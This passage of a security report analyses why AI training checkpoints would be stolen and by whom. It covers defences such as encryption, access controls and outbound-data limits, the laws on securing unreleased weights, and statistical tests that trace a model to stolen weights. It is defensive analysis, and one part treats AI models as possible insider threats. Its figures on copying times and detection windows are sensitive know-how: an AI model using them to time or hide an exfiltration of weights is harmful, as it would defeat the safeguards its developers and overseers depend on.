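| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.2 years | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 275 days | 116 days | 29 days |
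| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 days | 12 days | 3 days |

A thief who used 1,000 chips to complete the stolen run would finish more than a year later than someone who waited and then trained a new model. If the thief also waited, and newer methods worked equally well on the stolen design, the thief could finish in about a year and a half. But those methods would probably work less well, since some improvements require a different architecture. The realistic choices for a thief with a small cluster are therefore to go straight to learning-rate decay or to use the model as it is.

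### Stealing computation or stealing methods

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the essay, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that amount.

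The example run of 10²⁶ operations is larger than most Claude runs but may be smaller than the biggest. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computing than most. For a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a theft 60 per cent of the way through would save the thief with 10,000 chips only 52 days and $25 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent 200 times that amount on research computing in 2024.

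Stolen methods could be worth far more than the checkpoint. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a thief who stole methods a year ahead of their own could train the example model from scratch in 48 days, less than half the time needed to complete the stolen run. Later runs would benefit too, until others published or rediscovered the methods.

Anthropic seems to value its methods in much the same way. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

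But fast algorithmic progress can also make weights more valuable, because a checkpoint contains the results of methods the thief may not have. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If that lag came entirely from methods, a developer seven months behind would need 2.8 times as much computation to train the same model. With 10,000 chips, that would take 823 days instead of 289. Completing a stolen run would take between 116 and 329 days, depending on how much of the efficiency came with the stolen design. The theft would save that developer at least 494 days, nearly three times as much as it would save a thief who already had the original developer's methods.

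Post-training methods matter too. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A thief who took a base model as good as o3's could still end up with a much weaker product if their reinforcement learning was worse.

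In the same essay, Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and 机器之心 explains that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

### A rival laboratory

A rival with 100,000 chips would save only 17 days by completing the stolen run instead of starting from scratch. It would risk lawsuits, losing customers, and employees refusing to take part or reporting the theft. It would also have to fit the victim's design into its own training software. If it were about as advanced as the victim, it would gain more from the victim's research archive than from the checkpoint.

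A rival can also train its own model on released models' answers, without breaking into anything. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that such campaigns need no access to weights. They also save the companies' own scarce computing power, because American servers generate the data.

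This works only for models that the rival can query, so theft is more useful when the target is unreleased. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. A laboratory that stole it could use it to speed up its own research and might overtake competitors. But a model needs extensive post-training before it can do research, so a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training would give the thief this advantage only after months of further work.

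### A state short of chips

China is the state most often discussed in connection with checkpoint theft, and it has far less computing power than the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

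Even so, China could easily find enough chips to finish one stolen model. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of market research, puts shipments of AI accelerators in China at about 2 million in the first half of 2026. The thief's 10,000 chips would be half a per cent of that, although many of the accelerators shipped are slower than the chips in the example. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, but a government would be unlikely to want to put a secretly stolen model on a foreign company's machines.

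The shortage would matter more if the state tried to use the model widely. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stolen weights save the thief only the cost of training, which it estimates falls fourfold each year for a given model as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. If models need a lot of computation for each answer, running them at the scale of a leading company would cost much more than training did. A state could avoid much of this problem by keeping the model for a few purposes, such as intelligence analysis or military research, where a small number of users might justify a high cost per answer.

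Theft would also be relatively cheap for states. RAND points out that an intelligence service maintains its staff, tools and infrastructure for many operations, so one more attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. The service could justify stealing a checkpoint worth a few tens of millions of dollars, and would not need to sell the model or admit to having it. A state that is behind in both methods and chips therefore has the most to gain from late checkpoints. A smaller state with 1,000 chips could still run the model, or spend 289 days on a decay phase.

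### A criminal group

A criminal group would most likely want to sell or ransom the checkpoint. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model but doubts that the market is that valuable, partly because open models are close behind. In the example, a buyer with 10,000 chips and up-to-date methods should pay no more than $83 million for the computation it saves. If the group took three months to find a buyer, that limit should fall to about $53 million at the sixfold rate. A buyer with poor methods might pay more.

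Selling a stolen checkpoint would be awkward because, although the buyer could test the model before paying, the seller could not prove that nobody else had a copy. There would be few potential buyers, and some might be police. The group could instead charge people to use the model, but Banerjee expects it could not match the prices of large companies, which run models more cheaply. An unfinished model would first need post-training. The group behind the Fireworks breach had an easier way to make money, since stolen access to running models sells without any of this work.

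A ransom demand would also be weak if it concerned only the weights. The developer would still have its own copies, so the group would have to threaten to publish or sell the weights. Paying would not guarantee that the group deleted its files, and the model might be out of date within months. The group could ask for more if the files revealed methods, customers' data or something embarrassing about how the developer trained the model.

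### A group that can only run or lightly tune the model

Most people who obtained a checkpoint could not finish training it. With 100 chips, even the decay phase in the example would take almost eight years. Running the model is much easier. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the server would cost $384 a day. Light instruction tuning would add little to the cost.

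Such a group would have to compare the stolen model with open models, which are legal to download and already post-trained. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts the American lead over Chinese models, many of which are open, at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with six-month-old methods is about as good as one trained with today's methods on 41 per cent as much computation, or 17 per cent if the methods are a year old. By this rough measure, a checkpoint stolen after 10 per cent of a frontier run would be worse than an open model of either age. One stolen at 60 per cent would have better underlying knowledge but might still be less useful until someone post-trained it.

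A small group would want a closed model mainly to do something the developer blocks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights would pose the same risks as openly released ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations. The danger from a mid-run checkpoint depends on how much the model has already learned. A late base model could contain dangerous knowledge and have no training in refusing requests, while an early one would probably offer a malicious user little that open models don't.

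### Whether unfinished models are attractive targets

Unfinished and unreleased models are attractive to thieves partly because they exist months before the public can use them. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a pre-training loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An internal model from September scored 181.8 on Anthropic's capability index, higher than Fable 5.2's 179.4. Anthropic had released neither by early December. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that such models are the real theft risk for the United States. Even a month's head start matters, because a stock of computation loses about 14 per cent of its value in that time.

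These internal models had probably been through much more training than a mid-run checkpoint. A thief who took an earlier checkpoint could lose the head start while finishing the training. If the developer in the example was training on 100,000 chips, it would complete the remaining 40 per cent in 12 days, while the thief with 10,000 chips would need 116. The thief would do better to wait two weeks and steal the completed base model, if that was still possible.

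Developers may also guard intermediate files less carefully than finished ones. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way attackers get around a company's main defences, and saving checkpoints for testing and experiments can create many such copies. But finished models are exposed in other ways, because a company may run them on thousands of servers in several countries, while a mid-run checkpoint may never leave the training cluster and its storage. Security during training may also be improving. According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. At the sixfold rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by about 19 per cent over a delay of that length, so the company evidently thought the weights were worth protecting from the first day of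 training.

Some arguments against stealing checkpoints apply only to certain thieves. Finished weights are better for anyone who wants to use a model immediately. The experiments on continued pre-training suggest that a late checkpoint from before the decay phase may be a better starting point for someone with a lot of good data and a large cluster. A thief with too few chips can't complete an early run, but a decay phase takes only a quarter of the computation needed to complete the example run, and merging several checkpoints takes almost none.

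The thief would also be tied to another company's design. The model might run poorly on different chips, and the thief might not be able to add improvements that require another architecture. It could also have a weakness that only the original developers know how to fix. Cursor did well despite similar constraints, but it started from a finished model with published documentation. A thief could also use the stolen model to generate training data for a model they designed themselves, although a base model would first need enough post-training to answer well.

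A thief also has to decide when to act. Banerjee notes that a developer might tighten its security after a theft, so an attacker may get only one chance. That is a reason to pass up an early checkpoint and wait for a better model. But an intruder who might lose access at any moment would take whatever was there. A well-planned operation would therefore probably target late checkpoints, unreleased finished models or research archives, while early checkpoints are more likely to be stolen by opportunists.

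## Guarding, limiting and deleting checkpoints

A developer has to apply its defences roughly in order, starting with finding the copies, because it cannot encrypt, restrict or delete those it does not know about. Most of these defences are also harder to apply to a model in training than to a finished one, which does not change and only has to answer requests.

### An inventory of every copy

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, asks signatories to keep a secure register of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights. A register reduces the risk of forgotten copies and, after a break-in, helps the company work out which models the intruder could reach. Fireworks AI took a month to work this out.

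For a finished model, one entry per release and a list of servers might be enough. During training, the company in the earlier hypothetical inventory writes a checkpoint every 15 minutes, and test jobs, merges and side branches create more. That is too many to record by hand, so the software that saves a checkpoint has to add the entry automatically, with the run, step, contents, owner, locations and deletion date. Researchers lose some freedom because they have to use approved tools and can't put a spare copy in a project folder. Regular scans for large unregistered files would find some of the copies they make despite this rule.

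The register also needs protection, because its labels make a collection of research snapshots much more useful to a thief. The company should store it apart from the weights and let most employees see only the entries they need.

### Grading by what a checkpoint could become

An unfinished model's current test scores are a poor guide to how well it should be guarded. K2-V2 scored zero on a mathematics competition before mid-training and 46.9 after. A developer that set security by these scores alone would have guarded the model lightly until shortly before it became valuable.

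The EU code directs companies to base their security goal on a model's "current and expected capabilities". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes a similar rule from OpenAI. OpenAI's rule requires extra security during development for models that have reached, or that the company forecasts will reach, its most dangerous capability level. NVIDIA's policy restricts access to the weights when a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models" before deployment, but a model might not show those capabilities until late in a training run.

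A developer can forecast a checkpoint's potential from the planned length of the run and the results of its previous model. It can also branch off a short decay phase with a little instruction tuning, which brings out skill that isn't apparent in the raw checkpoint. This uses computing power, but developers such as Marin already do similar runs to choose their data. For models that nobody has assessed yet, RAND suggests protection by default if they might be risky.

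A checkpoint's security grade should rise as the training run progresses. Late main-run checkpoints, finished base models, reinforcement-learning checkpoints and versions without safeguards should get the highest grade. A small experimental model could get a low grade on its own, but a labelled set of a thousand such models should get a high one because it reveals the developer's methods.

A checkpoint's grade can also fall as it ages. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress used earlier, the computation in a checkpoint loses half its value in under five months. The danger of misuse lasts longer, at least until models with the same abilities are free to download, so a loss of commercial value alone is a bad reason to relax protection.

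Each grade then needs a matching standard of security. RAND's five levels are a common reference for this. SL1 should stop amateurs, and the other levels add the following:

| Level | Attackers a system should stop | Main requirements for stored weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | All copies on a few monitored systems | – |
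| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices, and software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with limits on output built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, except for production use | 8 |

The independent layers matter because a skilled attacker may know several software flaws that nobody else has discovered. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

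The top level would be especially awkward for research. The exception for production use lets a company serve customers, but researchers would have to work inside the closed network, and even people with permission couldn't take large amounts of data out. At SL3, RAND already wants code that reads the weights to be simple and to use as little outside software as possible, but training code is usually large, depends on many outside libraries and changes often.

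Companies aim lower for now. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in weapons development. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting such recommendations alone.

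### Fewer copies in fewer places

RAND places the centralisation of weights at SL2 because many other controls depend on it. The hypothetical company had 674 full-size copies of its model or closely related models. It could reduce that number by 84 per cent, to 108, by keeping one main-run checkpoint a day instead of four, backing up one in ten, deleting each evaluation copy after testing, and keeping only four states from each side branch and two candidates from each round of post-training. A thief would also have fewer late checkpoints to merge.

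Files in one storage system are close to a single target, so a company would gain more by running its tests inside the training cluster's security boundary than by deleting some of those files. That would leave intruders one fewer system to attack. Testing would then compete with training for machines, and outside evaluators would need special arrangements. A company can't remove every duplicate, because it needs some to recover from crashes and to run reinforcement learning.

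Dropping the optimizer state would make each checkpoint quicker to steal, but keeping it gives little protection because a thief who can read the full checkpoint can copy only the weights.

### Encryption with central keys

Encryption makes stored files useless to anyone without the key. In a common arrangement, the process works like this:

1. The saving program creates a random key for one checkpoint and encrypts the files with it.
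2. A central key service encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves the service's own hardware.
3. The program stores the encrypted key beside the checkpoint and erases the original from memory.
4. A job that needs the checkpoint asks the service to unlock the key. The service checks the job's permissions and records the request.

Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, covers "intermediate checkpoint results". Amazon stores them with 256-bit encryption and keeps the keys in a central service. It also encrypts temporary copies for experiments. The EU code asks companies to encrypt weights with at least 256-bit security and to decrypt them only into non-persistent memory.

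Encrypting checkpoints with keys controlled by a separate service protects against someone who steals a disk, copies a backup or takes over a storage administrator's account. It doesn't stop an intruder who can pose as a legitimate training job, because the service will unlock the key for that job. Researchers also can't open a file without going through the service, and an outage of the service can halt training. A cluster that fails every two and a half hours has to reload its state almost ten times a day, and it needs the service each time.

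A server that runs the model for customers can decrypt the weights once and keep using them, but training machines produce new, unencrypted weights at every step and leave copies in staging areas and caches. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor keeps data in protected memory and proves which software it is running before the key service releases a key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. For training, it would have to cover thousands of GPUs and the traffic between them, and any slowdown would delay every training step.

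### Who and what can read the weights

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights through that account alone.

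Other ASL-3 controls allow only approved software to run on company devices and require extra reviews of changes to sensitive code. At the time, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

Approval by a second person works best when requests are rare. If each of the 1,100 experiments in the hypothetical inventory needed two approvals over 60 days, reviewers would face about 37 requests a day and might stop reading them carefully. A developer could let ordinary jobs run under automatic rules and require human approval only when someone wants to read or export the files directly.

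Much research doesn't require direct access to the weights. Anthropic's record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 for research tools that keep users away from them. Such a tool could run a test or start a fine-tuning job and return only the results. It would be less suitable for studying a model's internal workings, and an unusual experiment might have to wait until someone extended the tool.

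Experts disagree about how far to reduce access. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with permission to read them falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better tools make it easier to restrict access, because a researcher who can run every necessary test without copying the weights doesn't need permission to read them.

ASL-3 doesn't aim to stop insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or who can request it temporarily. Many researchers working on unfinished models are likely to have such access. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025; it had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company. RAND's SL3, despite its similar name, does aim to stop insiders.

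Access limits should apply to programs as well as people. The EU code treats AI models as possible insider threats. It calls for companies to isolate them in sandboxes and to review, at least every six months, who and what can access unreleased weights. An AI agent that runs experiments should be able to read only the checkpoints its task requires.

Decoys can help catch an intruder who gets past these controls. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights. Decoys suit a large archive because no legitimate job has a reason to open one, so any attempt to read one is a strong warning.

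### Limits on outbound data

Large models take time to copy, and a developer can slow the copying further by limiting how fast data leaves the secure environment. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind as part of ASL-3. It wants to eventually make them low enough that it could usually detect a theft before the attacker finished copying the weights.

The minimum copying time is the file's size divided by the permitted rate. Anthropic has not published the rate it permits, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The file sizes are for the weights and the full training state of a 405-billion-parameter model.

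| Total outbound limit | 0.8 TB, weights only | 5.7 TB, full training state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 11 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.8 hours | 13 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 18 hours | 5.3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 7.4 days | 53 days |

The delay is useful only if someone notices in time. If S is the size of the weights and D is the time the company needs to detect and stop a transfer, the limit must satisfy:

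rate < S/D

If a theft takes one day to detect, the limit on outbound data must be below 74 megabits a second to prevent a full 0.8-terabyte checkpoint from being sent out before then. If detection takes a week, the limit must be below 11 megabits a second. Compression weakens any such limit, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

A service that sends out text can work under a fairly tight limit on outbound data. A data centre producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send 32 megabits a second. At that rate, sending out 0.8 terabytes would take only 2.3 days, so the company would still need to detect a theft quickly.

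Training involves far more traffic. The hypothetical company sends one 14-terabyte backup to a second site every two and a half days, an average of about 520 megabits a second. Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs could need roughly 200 gigabits a second, on average, to restore failed replicas, some of them in different buildings. The boundary therefore has to enclose all the training buildings, and backups need a separate channel that can send data only to the approved site. Researchers also can no longer copy large files to their own machines.

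Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and disruptive. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit so that an attacker who controls the software can't raise it. Anthropic says that introducing limits also forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to threats. Developers can get this benefit even if their limits aren't very low.

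### Deleting by destroying keys

Deleting a file the ordinary way often leaves copies behind. A backup may still contain it, and a storage system may keep old data on disk until something overwrites it. If every copy is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including any that a thief took without the key.

For this to work, each checkpoint needs its own key, or must share one only with checkpoints that the developer plans to delete at the same time. The key service must also destroy every backup of that key. RAND's SL5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy" that bars alternative ways of retrieving keys. Such a policy makes deletion more certain, but a mistake can then permanently destroy months of work. A waiting period and approval by two people would reduce that risk.

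Destroying a key has no effect on decrypted copies. The developer also has to clear the weights from memory and look for exports saved elsewhere. Merged models and later checkpoints survive too, because they are encrypted with their own keys, and they contain much of what the deleted checkpoint had learned.

Deletion is simpler for a retired model, because the company can shut down the servers and then destroy the key. During training, engineers may need a checkpoint that seemed unnecessary to recover from a later failure. They could delete routine saves after a few days and decide about the rest when the run is over.

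### What to keep

Old checkpoints are still useful after a training run ends. Researchers can repeat an experiment from the same starting point or find out when a model acquired a dangerous skill. Auditors can look for hidden tampering, for example by checking whether a suspicious behaviour appeared suddenly after someone changed the data. Choi and colleagues found that traces of particular training data fade, so closely spaced checkpoints help. Future researchers may also be able to test old checkpoints for problems that nobody can detect now.

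In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that it uses extensively inside the company from then on. This keeps old models available for study, but Anthropic also has to guard them for that long. It doesn't have to keep the intermediate checkpoints that led to those models.

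The case for deletion is that a thief can't steal a checkpoint that no longer exists. An archive can reveal methods and provide several late checkpoints to merge, and a developer that has finished a model may never need most of the files again. Here is what three policies would leave from the hypothetical company's 60-day run:

| Policy after the run | What remains | Time between checkpoints | Main risk |
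|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every save online | 5,760 full states, 81 petabytes | 15 minutes | One break-in could expose the whole run |
| Keep one save every five days offline | 12 full states, 168 terabytes | 5 days | Theft by an insider or from the storage site |
| Delete everything except the final model | One set of weights, 2 terabytes | None | Loss of evidence and of the ability to go back |

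Offline storage means disks or tapes with no network connection. An intruder on the company's network can't read them, but researchers have to request a copy and wait for it. One person could also carry 168 terabytes on about ten 18-terabyte tape cartridges, so the company should encrypt the tapes and keep the keys somewhere else.

Keeping a sparse set of checkpoints offline seems the best default for most large runs. If the 12 saves contain full training states and the company has kept the data and code, it can recreate a missing checkpoint by repeating part of the run. That could take up to five days on the original cluster, and small differences in the order of calculations might prevent an exact match. For a run where tampering is a serious concern, a denser offline archive could be worth the extra risk. For small experiments, the company may need to keep only the results and settings,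 but it would still have to guard these closely because they contain much of the know-how.

### Whether company policies cover unfinished models

Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 include measures to protect weights, but few clearly cover unfinished models. In the passages METR quotes on weight security, only Amazon mentions intermediate checkpoints by name. Cohere says it restricts internal access to unreleased weights more strictly than other access. Microsoft applies baseline protection to any model that triggers its early assessment for dangerous capabilities, and would probably use physical bandwidth limits for models at its highest risk level.

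OpenAI's policy applies extra controls during development if the company expects a model to become dangerous enough, so it can cover a checkpoint that is still weak. Meta lets only a core research team access a model it judges to be high-risk. This could also protect an unfinished model, but only after Meta had assessed it.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires it to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which concern model weights in general. The company also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats. Its public Risk Reports cover only released models and internally deployed ones that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. They would normally leave out a mid-run checkpoint used only for recovery and testing.

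These policies address dangerous capabilities more than stolen research. A small experimental model that reveals a valuable training method may pose no direct danger, so a company could follow its safety policy without giving that model special protection.

### What the laws and the EU code cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. The state's Attorney General can enforce civil penalties for violations.

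The word "unreleased" seems broad enough to include unfinished models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the law applies to developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a company doesn't have to finish the run. But the framework covers frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is less clear whether a checkpoint counts before its run passes that threshold. Many complete models don't reach it, including, by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026.

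The definition would exclude a small research snapshot trained from scratch but not a branch of a frontier model, because the law adds the computation used in later training to that of the original run.

The theft of a checkpoint might also not trigger California's reporting rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident, but under the final law it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

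The EU code is more detailed and applies "along the entire model lifecycle". Its measures for unreleased weights include the register, encryption and access reviews described above. Companies must plan for insiders and for outside attackers as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, the company must report the breach within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

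It is unclear whether the security commitment covers early checkpoints, because it exempts any model less capable than one anyone can download, and the comparison under the code applies to a single version of the model. A company could argue that an early checkpoint is a separate version and therefore exempt, even if the finished model would be among the most capable in the world. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to consider expected capabilities, and a cautious company would protect the whole training run from the start.

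The code usually wouldn't cover small research snapshots, because it applies only to models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies must protect the weights of covered models until they publish or "securely" delete them. The code's glossary doesn't define secure deletion, so it is unclear whether destroying the encryption keys would be enough. Companies must also keep certain descriptions and test results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but this requirement doesn't cover the weights.

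New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the same requirement as California's to address the security of unreleased weights. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version also follows California on which models it covers. The Act would therefore probably cover an unfinished frontier model but not a small independent research snapshot, with the same doubt about frontier checkpoints below the computing threshold.

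## Recognising a model trained from a stolen checkpoint

A developer who suspects that a rival's model was trained from a stolen checkpoint can get the better evidence from traces that training rarely removes, such as the random numbers a model started from. Looking for matching files doesn't work because further training changes nearly every weight. Comparing the two models' answers is unreliable. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that the text predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were.

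### What further training leaves in place

Two models can work equally well with entirely different weights, because many choices inside a network are arbitrary. The random starting weights settle those choices, and training tends not to change them. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) gives the general argument, and a two-weight example illustrates it. Suppose the loss depends on weights a and b only through a² + b². Gradient descent then moves the point (a, b) straight towards or away from zero, so its direction from zero stays the same. A model that starts at (3, 4) might end at (6, 8), and one that starts at (4, −3) might end at (8, −6), with the same loss.

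In a language model, the same thing happens in a space with thousands of dimensions. The argument is exact for plain gradient descent and Muon, but only approximate for Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Even so, Zhang and Goldstein found clear matches between models and descendants trained with AdamW on trillions of extra tokens.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The test by Zhu and colleagues requires both models' weights but no training records. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the evidence must overturn, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The models therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained only on the other's answers.

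Each layer has thousands of hidden units, small calculations that run side by side in an arbitrary order. The test has three steps:

1. A program pairs every hidden unit in a layer of one model with the most similar available unit in the other.
2. It calculates a rank correlation, r, which is 1 if unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, and close to 0 if the pairs are random.
3. It converts r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between independent models, and combines the layers.

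For h units, the conversion uses:

t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

When the correlation r is small, the t-statistic is roughly r√h, where h is the number of units. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a t of 10, which would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tries.

The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for the related pairs were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number their software could handle. Two models that they trained on the same data from different random starts showed no significant match. The test also linked Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2, which agrees with Mistral's account.

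These exact p-values require models with the same architecture and undisguised weights. A second version of the test works across different architectures, tolerates some disguises and can find individual copied layers. Its results behave like p-values in experiments, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

### Using the order of the training data

If the suspect model is available only as a service, the owner may still be able to use its own training records. A model's memorisation of a text fades as training continues, so the model keeps a faint trace of the order in which it saw its data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this trace to test ownership. The owner needs the ordered training data and enough queries to measure or estimate the probabilities that the suspect model gives to passages from that data.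 The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's randomly shuffled training run.

The test measures the rank correlation between each passage's probability and its position in the run. The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but by the formula above, a large sample makes up for a weak correlation. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 also gives a t of 10. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the researchers subtracted an unrelated model's score, which cut the number of queries about tenfold.

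They tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, and the three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text. The test also exposed a labelling error in the Pythia series, where one model had evidently been trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation stated.

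An owner with only text from the suspect model has a harder task. One method looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the owner's training run on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model predicts the suspect text better than the retrained copies. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half of trials ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 0.06. In experiments on very small models, this method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as many documents as were used in the original training.

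### Marks placed in the weights

A developer can also prepare for theft by adding a hidden mark to each copy of a model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a 128-bit mark that records when and where the copy was made. They spread it over randomly chosen weights in one layer and added an error-correcting code, which lets a decoder repair some damaged bits. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU.

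The mark works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a developer hides one bit in R weights by raising or lowering each by 6σ/√R in a secret pattern, where σ is the typical spread of the weights. With 10,000 weights, each changes by only 6 per cent of σ. To read the bit, the developer reverses the sign of every weight that the pattern lowered, then adds up all R weights. The mark contributes R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R to the total, which is six times the contribution of about σ√R from random variation in the original weights.

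To check for the mark, the owner needs the secret pattern, the suspect's weights and a record of which mark went into which copy. Under the null hypothesis that the suspect's weights have no connection with the mark, the decoded bits would be random, and the chance of all 128 matching would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A match would also show which copy leaked, such as one on a test server or in a backup, which the other tests can't do.

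Marking is more complicated for checkpoints, because when training resumes from a marked copy, every later checkpoint carries the same mark. A developer would therefore do better to mark copies as they leave the training cluster and keep the files used to resume training unmarked.

### How the evidence holds up

| Evidence | Suspect model | Tokens of further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Llemma, from Llama 2 | 750 billion | p < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
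| Embeddings (Zhang and Goldstein) | Qwen2.5 with a new tokenizer | 12 billion | p ≈ 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | OLMo | 544 billion | p < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | OLMo-1.7 | 2,300 billion | p < 10⁻⁴ |
| Mark in the weights (Brown and colleagues) | Model with one marked layer | 1.2 million | All 128 bits recovered |

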